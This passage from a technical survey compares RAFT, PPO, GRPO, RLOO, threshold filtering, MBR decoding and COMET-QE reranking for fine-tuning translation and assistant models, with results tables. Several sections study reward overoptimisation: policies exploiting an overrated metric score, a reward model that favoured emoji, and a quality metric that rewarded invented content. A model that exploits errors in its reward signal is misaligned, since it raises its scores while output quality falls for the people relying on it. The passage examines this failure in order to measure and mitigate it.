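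### Filtering with a threshold

Filtering keeps every training pair whose score reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{D}_\tau=\{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D} : R(x,y)\ge\tau\}$$

In translation, $\mathcal{D}$ is usually a collection of existing sentence pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything. The program scores the whole collection once and can then unload the metric. To choose the cutoff, Ramos and colleagues ranked the pairs by COMET-QE, fine-tuned a model on subsets of different sizes, and kept the subset that gave the best results on development data.

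Suppose a collection contains the four example translations in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.75 removes A and C, leaving data that is 75% B and 25% D, with an average reward of 0.825. A model that fitted this data perfectly would have a higher expected reward than best-of-4 (0.825 compared with 0.821), but also a larger KL divergence from the original distribution (0.916 compared with 0.567). With a threshold, the divergence is the logarithm of the inverse of the share of the data that remains, here $\log(1/0.4)$.

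A system can also apply this rule while generating translations, sampling one at a time until one reaches the threshold. In the example, this takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average. Beirami and colleagues conclude that this procedure increases the reward more than best-of-n for a given amount of computation, but best-of-n increases it more for a given KL divergence. The example fits both findings.

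RAFT ranks the translations of each source sentence and keeps the top one, even if all of them are poor. A threshold removes a source sentence altogether if none of its translations scores high enough. If the metric tends to give lower scores to long sentences or sentences with technical vocabulary, the filtered data will contain fewer such sentences, and the model will get less practice on difficult text.

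### MBR decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also selects among candidates at run time, but with a reference-based metric such as COMET. There is no human reference for a new sentence, so the system uses its other candidates as substitutes. With $u(y',y)$ for the metric's score of translation $y$ against reference $y'$, it returns

$$\hat y_{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u\big(y^{(j)},y\big)$$

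Suppose the candidates are again A, A, B and D, and the metric gives 1 for identical translations, 0.8 for A against B, 0.4 for B against D and 0.3 for A against D. Averaged over all four candidates, the scores are 0.775 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for D. MBR decoding returns A, the translation most similar to the rest, while best-of-4 returns D from the same candidates. A translation that the policy generates often has many near-copies among the samples, which raise its average, so MBR decoding indirectly uses the policy's probabilities. This makes it less likely than best-of-n to pick an odd translation with an inflated score, but also less likely to pick a rare, excellent one.

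MBR decoding takes more computation than best-of-n because it compares every candidate with every other, while best-of-n needs only one metric score per candidate. For the 100 candidates that Ramos and colleagues used, this means 10,000 scores instead of 100. The difference in computing time can be smaller with COMET, which encodes each sentence separately, so the system can encode each candidate once and run only the small final network 10,000 times. BLEURT reads the two texts together, so its encodings can't be reused this way.

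The methods also differ in the models they need to have loaded:

| Method | In memory during training | In memory when the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic, starting model, reward model | policy |
| GRPO | policy, starting model, reward model | policy |
| RAFT | one model at a time | policy |
| Filtering | the metric first, then the policy | policy |
| Best-of-n | no training | policy, QE metric |
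| MBR decoding | no training | policy, reference-based metric |

Memory is only part of the cost, and the measured running times in later sections depend heavily on how many outputs each method generates.

### When the metric overrates a translation

Now suppose that the metric is wrong about D. It still gives D a score of 0.90, but D is a bad translation that deserves 0.20, while the other three scores are correct. The methods do exactly what they did before, since they only have access to the score. The last column gives the expected quality with the correct value for D:

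| Policy | Probability of D | Expected reward | KL divergence | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.100 | 0.730 | 0 | 0.660 |
| Optimum with KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.364 | 0.809 | 0.388 | 0.554 |
| Best-of-4, or one perfect round of RAFT | 0.344 | 0.821 | 0.567 | 0.581 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.825 | 0.916 | 0.650 |
| Best-of-16, or two perfect rounds of RAFT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 1.617 | 0.311 |

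Every method in the table raises the reward and lowers the quality. Threshold filtering lowers quality the least here because it treats B and D alike, whereas the other methods prefer D. It would lose this advantage at a threshold of 0.85, where only D would remain. KL divergence is a poor measure of the loss in quality, since threshold filtering moves the policy further than best-of-4 does but lowers quality less.

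A stronger KL penalty slows the process but can't reverse it. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of D rises only to 0.138 and the true quality falls only to 0.650. But the penalty applies the same rule to every translation, whether or not its reward is correct, so it also restrains B, which deserves its higher score. MBR decoding is less exposed to this error because it doesn't use the QE score, although it can favour translations that its own reference-based metric overrates.

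He and colleagues found a real example like D. For a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky, a COMET-QE checkpoint trained on Direct Assessments gave a correct English translation 2.84. A version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking got 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English got 4.58. Any method that ranks these three by score will choose the version with the invented rules.

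At run time, such a mistake affects only one sentence, because the weights don't change and the bad candidate is no more likely to appear in the next request. During training, the mistake changes the policy that generates the next batch. In the idealised example, a group of four samples contains D 34% of the time in the first round of RAFT and 81% in the second, and RAFT selects D whenever it appears.

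## PPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning compared on an assistant model

When Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT in 2023, they tested it against PPO on an assistant model. They started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. Each of its 112,000 training examples contains a conversation and two possible replies, one of which a human annotator preferred.

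The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA on the preferred replies. Then they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs, which picked the preferred reply in 75.48% of validation pairs. PPO and RAFT both started from the fine-tuned model and optimised for this reward model's score. In each round, RAFT sampled $K$ replies to each of 2,048 prompts and fine-tuned on the top-ranked ones.

These are the main results on 4,608 test prompts:

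| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, $K=32$, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |
| RAFT, $K=32$, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 150.0 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-preferred replies, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. In the main comparison, RAFT with $K=32$ at temperature 1.0 did better on both measures than PPO with a KL weight of 0.1.

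All the PPO and RAFT models in the table also scored higher than the human-preferred replies in the dataset, which averaged 1.873. But the scores come from the same reward model that the training targeted, so this mainly shows that both methods raised the score.

As an independent check, seven people compared replies to 100 random test prompts without knowing which model wrote them. RAFT with $K=32$ won 66 comparisons against PPO with a KL weight of 0.1, lost 14 and tied 20. Against PPO with a KL weight of 0.05, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24. The first result is clear, but the second is less certain, because two equally good models would split 76 decisive judgements at least this unevenly about one time in five. GPT-4, which judged each pair in both orders, favoured RAFT over the second PPO model more strongly than the human judges did, by 69 to 28.

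RAFT was also faster than PPO. On eight A40 graphics cards, it converged in 5 hours with $K=8$, 6.05 hours with $K=16$ and 7.05 hours with $K=32$, while the fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours. That PPO run used a KL weight of 0.01, so it was neither of the PPO models that the human judges saw.

### What K, temperature and the KL penalty do in RAFT

At a sampling temperature of 0.85, the final reward rose from 2.180 with $K=8$ to 2.251 with $K=16$ and 2.329 with $K=32$. More candidates give a better top candidate to learn from, but with diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that, for a bounded reward, the advantage of the best of $K$ samples over an average one grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 8 to 32 candidates raises this bound by only 29%.

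RAFT needed 15 to 18 rounds with $K=8$ but 10 to 12 with $K=32$. Overall, the larger $K$ required roughly 2.7 times as many samples but only 1.4 times the running time.

Lowering the sampling temperature gives the model better replies to imitate, but less varied ones. With $K=8$, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the average reward of the best candidate before any RAFT training from 2.48 to 3.41, but the final reward rose only from 2.143 to 2.198. At 0.7 the trained model's outputs were less varied, and its reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts, which suggests that it generalised less well from the narrower set of replies. Sampling 32 candidates at temperature 1.0 gave almost the same initial best-candidate reward (3.43) as sampling 8 at 0.7, and the trained model had a higher reward and more varied outputs. At still higher temperatures the model may produce random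 symbols, so Dong and colleagues recommend inspecting the selected replies before settling on a value.

The KL penalty seems less important for RAFT than for PPO. In RAFT with $K=8$ and temperature 1.0, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the reward from 2.143 to 2.029, but perplexity barely changed. In PPO, doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced perplexity from 4.469 to 4.156. RAFT stayed fluent without a penalty in this experiment. Omitting the penalty also saves the computation needed to compare the trained model with the original on every candidate.

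### How fair the comparison was to PPO

RAFT's lead in reward depends on $K$, the number of candidate replies per prompt. With $K=8$ and a temperature of 1.0, it scored 2.143, slightly below the better PPO run's 2.16. The $K=32$ model also had far more replies to choose from than PPO, which sampled only one per prompt. RAFT still had clearly better perplexity at similar rewards, although Dong and colleagues say that PPO may be preferable for users who want to change the model only slightly.

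The two methods also trained different numbers of weights. RAFT updated the whole model, while PPO ran out of memory, so it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. At the rank of 16 used here, the pair added to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has less than 1% as many weights as the matrix itself. Without a PPO run that updates every weight, or a RAFT run with LoRA, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithms.

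The PPO search covered three KL weights, two learning rates and two choices for the number of passes over each batch, which is a small grid for an algorithm known to be sensitive to its settings. However, the memory limit also put RAFT at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues had trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model with 81.73% validation accuracy. RAFT could have used it, since it loads one model at a time, but PPO could not, so both used the weaker one.

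Length may also have affected the human judgements, since RAFT's replies were 22% longer on average than those of PPO with a KL weight of 0.1, and people often prefer longer answers. Length doesn't explain the reward scores, though. At temperature 0.85, the replies with $K=32$ were shorter than those with $K=8$ and still scored higher.

### Other experiments with a learned reward

Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same dialogue data, also with LLaMA-7B. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with the human-preferred ones. RAFT won 63.3% of the time with four samples per prompt and 58.4% with two, while PPO won 32.0%. RAFT also beat PPO with Pythia-6.9B, and on a summarisation task, where RAFT won 73.2% of the time and PPO 67.6%.

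The large gap on LLaMA probably reflects a PPO run that went wrong. The PPO model's replies averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 62 for RAFT with four samples. The summarisation result is a better guide to the usual difference between the two methods.

An experiment with human judges found the opposite order. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a framework for testing such methods cheaply, trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and had crowdworkers compare its answers with those of an OpenAI model, Davinci003. PPO won 55.1% of comparisons and best-of-1024 selection won 50.7%. Expert iteration, here a single round of fine-tuning on the outputs of best-of-n selection, won 45.7%, barely more than the 44.3% won by the supervised model that all three methods started from. Each figure has a margin of about 1.7 points, so PPO's lead over expert iteration is too large to be due to chance.

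Expert iteration resembles a single round of RAFT, whereas Dong and colleagues needed at least ten, which may account for much of the difference. *AlpacaFarm* also tuned PPO first with cheap simulated judges. PPO often made answers longer in that experiment, and the crowdworkers preferred longer answers. These experiments don't establish whether PPO or RAFT is better in general. PPO can do better than a simple form of ranked fine-tuning, but it can also fail badly.

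RLOO, the policy gradient method that compares each sample with the others for the same prompt, is the more consistent competitor to RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it beat RAFT on both datasets and with both language models, whether each method used two or four samples. In the Pythia experiments, RLOO with two samples matched or came close to the reward of RAFT with four.

### Noise and errors in the reward

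Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to tolerate noisy rewards because it uses only their order. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT with $K=32$ was nearly unaffected. They reasoned that noise sometimes makes RAFT choose the second- or third-best reply, but even those are much better than an average one.

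Ahmadian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared RAFT with RLOO. With noise of 3 or 5, RAFT's reward fell far more than RLOO's. Both findings can be true, since this study used more noise and compared RAFT with a different algorithm. RAFT may well be more robust than PPO with its critic and less robust than RLOO.

RLOO could have an advantage over RAFT when replies score nearly the same. Suppose two replies score 1.50 and 1.49. RLOO gives them weights of +0.01 and −0.01, so the model hardly changes. RAFT fine-tunes on the first reply with a weight of 1, even if it scored higher only because of a tiny error in the reward model.

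The same mechanism could explain why RAFT performs poorly under strong KL penalties. The penalty can change which reply ranks highest, but RAFT still trains on that reply with full weight. With penalty weights from 0.25 to 1.0, Ahmadian and colleagues found that RAFT achieved less reward than RLOO and moved further from the starting model.

Systematic errors are harder to handle than noise. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model wrongly favoured emoji and the # sign, and the trained model soon inserted them in random places. They noticed because the selected replies had become less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected examples before fine-tuning. RAFT makes this repair easy because its training data is a set of texts that people can read.

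But it doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In another test, they trained against two weaker reward models and used the original one as a stand-in for true quality. Under both RAFT and PPO, quality first rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising or levelled off. With the weakest reward model (only 124 million parameters), RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO, but its quality then dropped significantly.

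### When a program can check the answer

Most recent comparisons replace PPO with GRPO and use tasks where a program can check the answer. For example, a reply to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 if the final number is right and 0 or −1 if it is wrong. On these tasks, RAFT usually keeps every correct reply instead of only the highest-scoring one, a procedure also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

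Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems and found that the methods ranked in the same order with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model as with Qwen. The LLaMA model's average accuracy rose from 13.1% before training to 25.9% with RAFT, 26.9% with PPO and 28.4% with GRPO. The team tuned all the methods, which makes this a fairer test of PPO than the original one.

Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO performs better. When all four sampled answers to a problem are wrong, plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 makes all four less probable, without any information about what would be better. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero, which effectively drops the problem from training. When they removed such problems from REINFORCE, its training reward improved considerably. When they also removed problems with only correct answers, accuracy on LLaMA reached 28.5%, level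 with GRPO. They conclude that GRPO works well mainly because it drops both kinds of problem.

Wrong answers still seem to help keep the model's outputs varied, which may be why GRPO eventually overtook RAFT. In the version of RAFT with PPO's ratios and clipping, raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. This change kept the outputs more varied and improved the later stage of training.

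Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that with a right-or-wrong reward GRPO is little more than repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. All correct answers in a group get the same positive advantage and all wrong ones the same negative advantage. If a share $q$ of the group is correct, GRPO's formula gives

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

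One version of filtered fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics problems. But it also trained the model to make wrong answers less probable, so the result doesn't show that training only on positive examples, as RAFT does, is enough to match GRPO.

GRPO's formula also gives the most weight to rare correct answers on difficult problems. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73, while if three in four are correct, each gets 0.58. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives every correct answer the same weight, and easy problems supply most of them.

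*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a striking case of this imbalance in a controlled experiment. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on at most 100 problems, using either rejection-sampling fine-tuning or GRPO. Each problem required the model to filter and transform a range of integers and compute a final number. A third of the problems in the mixed training set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that rejection sampling kept. The model's test accuracy was 67.3% before training, 65.9% to 69.6% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 74.3% to 78.8% after GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems.

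Chaudhry's experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the original RAFT comparison. Rejection sampling and GRPO both used LoRA, and they drew the same number of samples on two of the three problem sets. Rejection sampling was also tuned over 27 runs, while GRPO used a single published recipe with small changes. But in the main comparison, rejection sampling drew all its answers from the starting model, whereas RAFT draws new ones from the model as it improves. When Chaudhry repeated the sampling three times, accuracy on one problem set rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. This closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO, and more rounds might close more of it.

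GRPO also outperformed RAFT in a test that used fresh samples throughout training. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to read two to five programs and identify the correct one without running them. At all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), the models trained with GRPO were about 12.6 percentage points more accurate than those trained with RAFT. At the two larger sizes, RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell.

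RAFT was much cheaper, at $12.91 per training step for the largest model compared with $36.99 for GRPO. However, halving the reasoning length allowed in GRPO training cut its cost to $14.90 and still gave 68.9% accuracy, about the same as RAFT's.

### How far these results apply to learned scores

GRPO skips prompts whose responses are all wrong, which Xiong and colleagues consider its main strength, but a learned score removes this filter. Suppose four translations of a sentence are all poor and score 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29. A right-or-wrong check would fail all four, and neither GRPO nor RAFT would learn from them. With the learned scores, RAFT fine-tunes on the first translation, and GRPO normalises the scores and trains on magnified differences that may be errors.

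A program that checks final answers is rarely wrong, so a method that achieves a higher reward usually gives more correct answers. When the reward comes from a learned model, the method that raises it most may simply start exploiting the model's errors sooner. GRPO's accuracy gains on mathematics and code therefore don't imply equal gains in the quality of translations or conversations.

Developers still use reinforcement learning with learned rewards where no program can check the result. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training an open assistant model with a learned reward on the prompts from HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the original RAFT experiment. A penalty lowered the scores of overly long replies. The developers also tried HelpSteer3, a more diverse set of prompts, but the reward model could not score the replies reliably. The reward rose slowly while the assistant got worse at scientific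 reasoning and following instructions.

Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison of RLOO and RAFT provides some support for learning from all samples when rewards are learned. Averaged over their three experiments, RLOO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than RAFT's with two samples per prompt and 2.4 points higher with four. RAFT gained more from the additional samples, and its best results against PPO came with 32.

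## COMET-QE in a translation system: filtering, PPO and reranking compared

Ramos and colleagues tested COMET-QE as a data filter, a PPO reward and a run-time selector in the same translation system, so we can see what each use adds to the others. They judged the results with automatic metrics, and the best-scoring method depends on the metric.

### The models and data

The team fine-tuned T5-Large, a general language model from Google, to translate from English into German and French. They used two large, noisy WMT datasets, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and over 40 million for French. They also used two small datasets from the 2017 IWSLT campaign on spoken language translation, with 215,000 pairs for German and 242,000 for French. They filtered only the WMT data, since filtering the small datasets might have left too little to train on.

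The paper cites the 2022 version of COMET and the 2020 version of COMET-QE. The COMET-QE citation suggests that the checkpoint was wmt20-comet-qe-da. Neural metric scores below are multiplied by 100.

For reranking, the usual name for best-of-n selection in translation, the system sampled 100 candidates per sentence, with top-k sampling at 300 and nucleus sampling at 0.6. This strict nucleus setting excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up about 40% of the probability at each step. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with some of the same authors, found that without any such limit on sampling, reranking usually gave much worse results than ordinary beam search.

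### PPO on beam-search outputs

For PPO, Ramos and colleagues used high-scoring beam-search outputs (beam size 5) instead of random samples. But low-scoring samples are also useful, because training can use them to make poor translations less likely.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two options using REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward. These are average BLEU scores over at least five runs:

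| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam-search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE on random samples | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |

The gains are small either way, but beam search achieved only 20% to 38% of the gain from sampling.

Beam search can also distort the KL penalty. PPO programs estimate the KL divergence from the generated tokens. This estimate can't be negative on average if the tokens are random samples from the trained model, but it can be if they are generated another way. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its reinforcement learning library warns that a negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus, which the model may then learn to increase instead of improving its outputs. The guide's examples are top-k sampling and a minimum output length, but beam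 search doesn't produce random samples from the model either. The PPO results below may therefore understate what PPO can do with COMET-QE.

### Filtering the training data

Ramos and colleagues increased the number of top-scoring pairs in steps of 100,000. For German, quality fell noticeably beyond 500,000 pairs, or 11% of the data. For French, the best size was 300,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data.

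They compared this filter with a random subset and with two filters that don't use human ratings. MUSE and XLM-R are methods for representing several languages in one vector space, and these filters keep the pairs whose source and translation have similar vectors. The table gives the results of supervised fine-tuning on each set:

| Training data | German BLEU | German COMET | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET | French BLEURT |
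|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| Random subset | 34.43 | 83.9 | 74.3 | 31.27 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| XLM-R subset | 33.24 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 25.04 | 77.4 | 57.1 |
| MUSE subset | 35.10 | 85.1 | 74.3 | 35.49 | 80.1 | 67.5 |
| COMET-QE subset | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |

The COMET-QE filter gave the best result in every column. COMET scores may be biased because COMET is closely related to the metric used to choose the data, but BLEU and BLEURT also improved in both languages.

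On French, the random subset raised COMET by 1.4 points, about three quarters of the gain from COMET-QE filtering. A random subset has the same average quality as the full data, so this part of the gain must come from something other than data quality, perhaps from how training on the full 40 million pairs went. The random subset didn't improve BLEU or BLEURT, so the filter's gains on those metrics are better evidence that it helps. MUSE came within 0.13 BLEU and 0.4 COMET of COMET-QE on French. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing badly matched pairs, which doesn't require a metric trained on human ratings.

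The XLM-R filter lowered BLEU and BLEURT in both languages, but on German it raised COMET slightly and COMET-QE from 39.5 to 41.8. COMET uses XLM-R as its encoder, so the filter may have kept sentence pairs that COMET metrics tend to score too highly.

The French gain of 1.9 COMET points isn't necessarily a larger improvement in translation quality than the German gain of 1.1. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that the metric's range of scores differs between translation directions and that its scale may not be linear.

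### Does PPO need filtered data?

Ramos and colleagues conclude that filtering is crucial for getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning. They ran PPO with COMET-QE as the reward on both filtered and unfiltered data:

| Supervised data | PPO data | German BLEU | German COMET | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET | French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
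| All | all | 34.21 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 35.50 | 82.2 | 68.0 |
| All | filtered | 35.48 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 35.90 | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| Filtered | none | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| Filtered | filtered | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 82.4 | 68.1 |

On German, PPO added 1.2 COMET points with or without filtering, so the COMET gains from filtering and PPO add up. The effect on BLEU did depend on filtering. PPO lowered BLEU by 0.8 without filtering but raised it by 0.5 with filtering.

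On French, PPO on unfiltered data had a COMET score of 82.2, almost as high as the 82.4 for PPO on filtered data. Filtering and PPO seem to fix largely the same problems here, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other. Filtering still gives PPO a better starting point, but these results don't show that PPO depends on it.

Filtering only the PPO data made little difference to COMET in either language. This makes sense because PPO with COMET-QE doesn't use the human translations, so removing bad ones changes only which source sentences the model trains on.

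PPO also didn't improve BLEURT once the supervised data had been filtered. On the small IWSLT datasets, it lowered BLEURT from 74.8 to 74.7 for German and from 73.3 to 72.9 for French. BLEURT is the only neural metric in the comparison outside the COMET family, so these results weaken the claim that PPO improves translations across all metrics.

### The choice of reward made little difference

Ramos and colleagues also ran PPO with BLEU as the reward. On each of the four datasets, the BLEU and COMET-QE rewards gave results within about 0.4 points of each other on BLEU, COMET, COMET-QE and BLEURT. On filtered German data, training on BLEU gave a slightly higher COMET-QE score than training on COMET-QE did (45.0 compared with 44.7), and training on COMET-QE gave a higher BLEU score (35.96 compared with 35.55).

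The team attributes the higher BLEU score to neural metrics providing a better training signal. That doesn't explain why BLEU was the better reward for raising COMET-QE. Part of the gain may have little to do with the reward.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that reinforcement learning may help translation models mainly by shifting probability towards tokens that are already likely, which makes the models' distributions more peaked. If every token gets the same positive reward, the updates cancel out on average, but each one raises the probability of the sampled token, which is usually a likely one. In a simulation with a constant reward, a single update reduced the average entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, from 2.9 to 2.85. When they trained a real translation model with a BLEU-based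 reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer dispute this account in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), where they found no notable gain from a constant reward. PPO's critic should also weaken the effect, because the advantages fall to zero once the critic has learned to predict a constant reward. But training PPO on beam-search outputs uses only translations that are already likely, which could make the policy's distribution more peaked in another way. A control run with a constant reward would show how much of the improvement came from COMET-QE.

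### PPO against reranking

At run time, Ramos and colleagues tested two ways of choosing among the 100 candidates: reranking with COMET-QE and MBR decoding with COMET. All rows in this table start from the German model fine-tuned on filtered data, and PPO used COMET-QE as its reward:

| German (WMT16) | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered baseline | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
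| PPO | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Reranking | 31.46 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| MBR decoding | 33.58 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 |
| PPO and reranking | 32.73 | 87.3 | 53.2 | 76.3 |
| PPO and MBR decoding | 34.61 | 88.2 | 50.1 | 77.2 |

The French results show larger changes:

| French (WMT15) | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered baseline | 35.62 | 80.5 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
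| PPO | 36.25 | 82.4 | 17.7 | 68.1 |
| Reranking | 29.99 | 82.8 | 39.1 | 66.2 |
| MBR decoding | 34.89 | 85.0 | 27.0 | 69.8 |
| PPO and reranking | 32.61 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 67.6 |
| PPO and MBR decoding | 35.47 | 84.9 | 28.8 | 70.0 |

Reranking raised COMET-QE much more than PPO did, by 11.8 points compared with 2.7 on German. Reranking can return a rare candidate if it appears even once among the 100, whereas policy gradients are slow to make rare outputs common. In simulations by Choshen and colleagues, REINFORCE failed to make the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps unless that token started as the second most probable.

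The higher COMET-QE scores didn't come with comparable gains on the other metrics. Reranking lowered BLEU by 4.0 points on German and 5.6 on French. It left BLEURT unchanged on German and lowered it on French.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that PPO with filtering is significantly better than reranking methods, but the results depend on the metric. On BLEU, PPO beat both reranking and MBR decoding on all four datasets. On COMET, it lost to both methods on all four. On BLEURT, reranking lost to PPO on the French WMT data, tied on the German WMT data and won on both IWSLT datasets, while MBR decoding beat PPO on all four by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

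In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used human rankings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems to estimate how often people agree with a metric for a given difference in its score. By these estimates, people would agree with reranking's COMET lead of 0.4 over PPO on German a little over 70% of the time, and with PPO's BLEU lead of 4.5 between 85% and 90% of the time. BLEU is also more reliable for comparing versions of the same system than for comparing unrelated ones. In the study, people agreed with a 2-point BLEU difference about 90% of the time for versions of one system and about 55% of the time for unrelated systems.

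These figures favour PPO, but they come from translation systems that don't pick their outputs by a neural metric. A system that does may choose good translations whose wording differs from the human reference, which BLEU would penalise unfairly. It may also choose bad translations that both COMET-QE and COMET overrate. We can't tell from the automatic scores which of these happened.

### What human raters thought of reranking

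The earlier study by Fernandes and colleagues did include human raters, though it didn't test PPO. They scored translations from 1 (no shared meaning) to 5 (perfect). The systems reranked up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE, or chose among 50 by MBR decoding with COMET:

| Method | WMT20 German | WMT20 Russian | IWSLT German | IWSLT French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
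| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with several signals | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |

Reranking with COMET-QE raised COMET on all four datasets, but human raters scored its translations lower than beam search's on all four, though the difference on IWSLT German was negligible. Annotators who marked individual errors in the WMT20 translations also found the reranked ones worse. Reranking increased major errors from 139 to 204 on German and critical errors from 49 to 80 on Russian. At least in these experiments, the drop in BLEU reflected worse translations, not just different wording.

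PPO therefore probably also beat COMET-QE reranking in Ramos and colleagues' experiments, even though reranking had higher COMET scores. The evidence is indirect because the translation models were different and nobody rated the PPO outputs.

MBR decoding is a stronger competitor. Human raters scored it significantly higher than beam search on both IWSLT datasets and about the same on the other two. In the error annotations, its overall score was better than beam search's on Russian but worse on German. Given these results and its consistent lead on BLEURT, there is little reason to think that PPO is better than MBR decoding.

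The last row of the table suggests that the problem with reranking is its reliance on a single QE metric. The reranker in that row had the highest or joint-highest rating in three of the four columns. It used a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability, with weights tuned on separate data to give high COMET scores. A bad candidate then has to score well on several metrics at once, and the log-probability term penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the translation model.

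### Combining PPO with MBR decoding

A developer can train with PPO and also select among candidates at run time. On the WMT data, PPO followed by MBR decoding gave the highest BLEURT scores in the comparison, 77.2 on German and 70.0 on French. It also recovered part of the BLEU that MBR decoding alone had lost.

The IWSLT results are less favourable. Adding PPO to MBR decoding lowered BLEURT from 75.6 to 75.4 on German and from 75.0 to 74.0 on French. But on French it raised BLEU from 39.04 to 44.07, the largest change in BLEU from adding PPO to MBR decoding on any dataset.

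PPO seems to make a model's outputs more alike, which leaves less variety for the selection step. A single translation from the German PPO model scored 44.7 on COMET-QE, compared with 42.0 for the baseline, but the best of 100 candidates scored 53.2 after PPO and 53.8 without it. The same reversal occurred on the other three datasets, and on the French WMT data the best candidate's score fell from 39.1 to 36.1. If PPO had improved every candidate, the best of 100 would have improved too.

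Less variety can sometimes help. MBR decoding without PPO occasionally returned repetitive translations. Given a short English headline quoting the German politician Horst Seehofer, for example, it produced a correct translation and then repeated it until the output broke off. With PPO, the system translated the headline once. Ramos and colleagues found that MBR decoding alone did noticeably worse on exceptionally long sentences, which they link to such repetitions. COMET may not penalize the repetition because each repeated sentence is correct, so the output stays close in meaning to the other candidates.

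### How many sentences it takes to recover the cost of PPO

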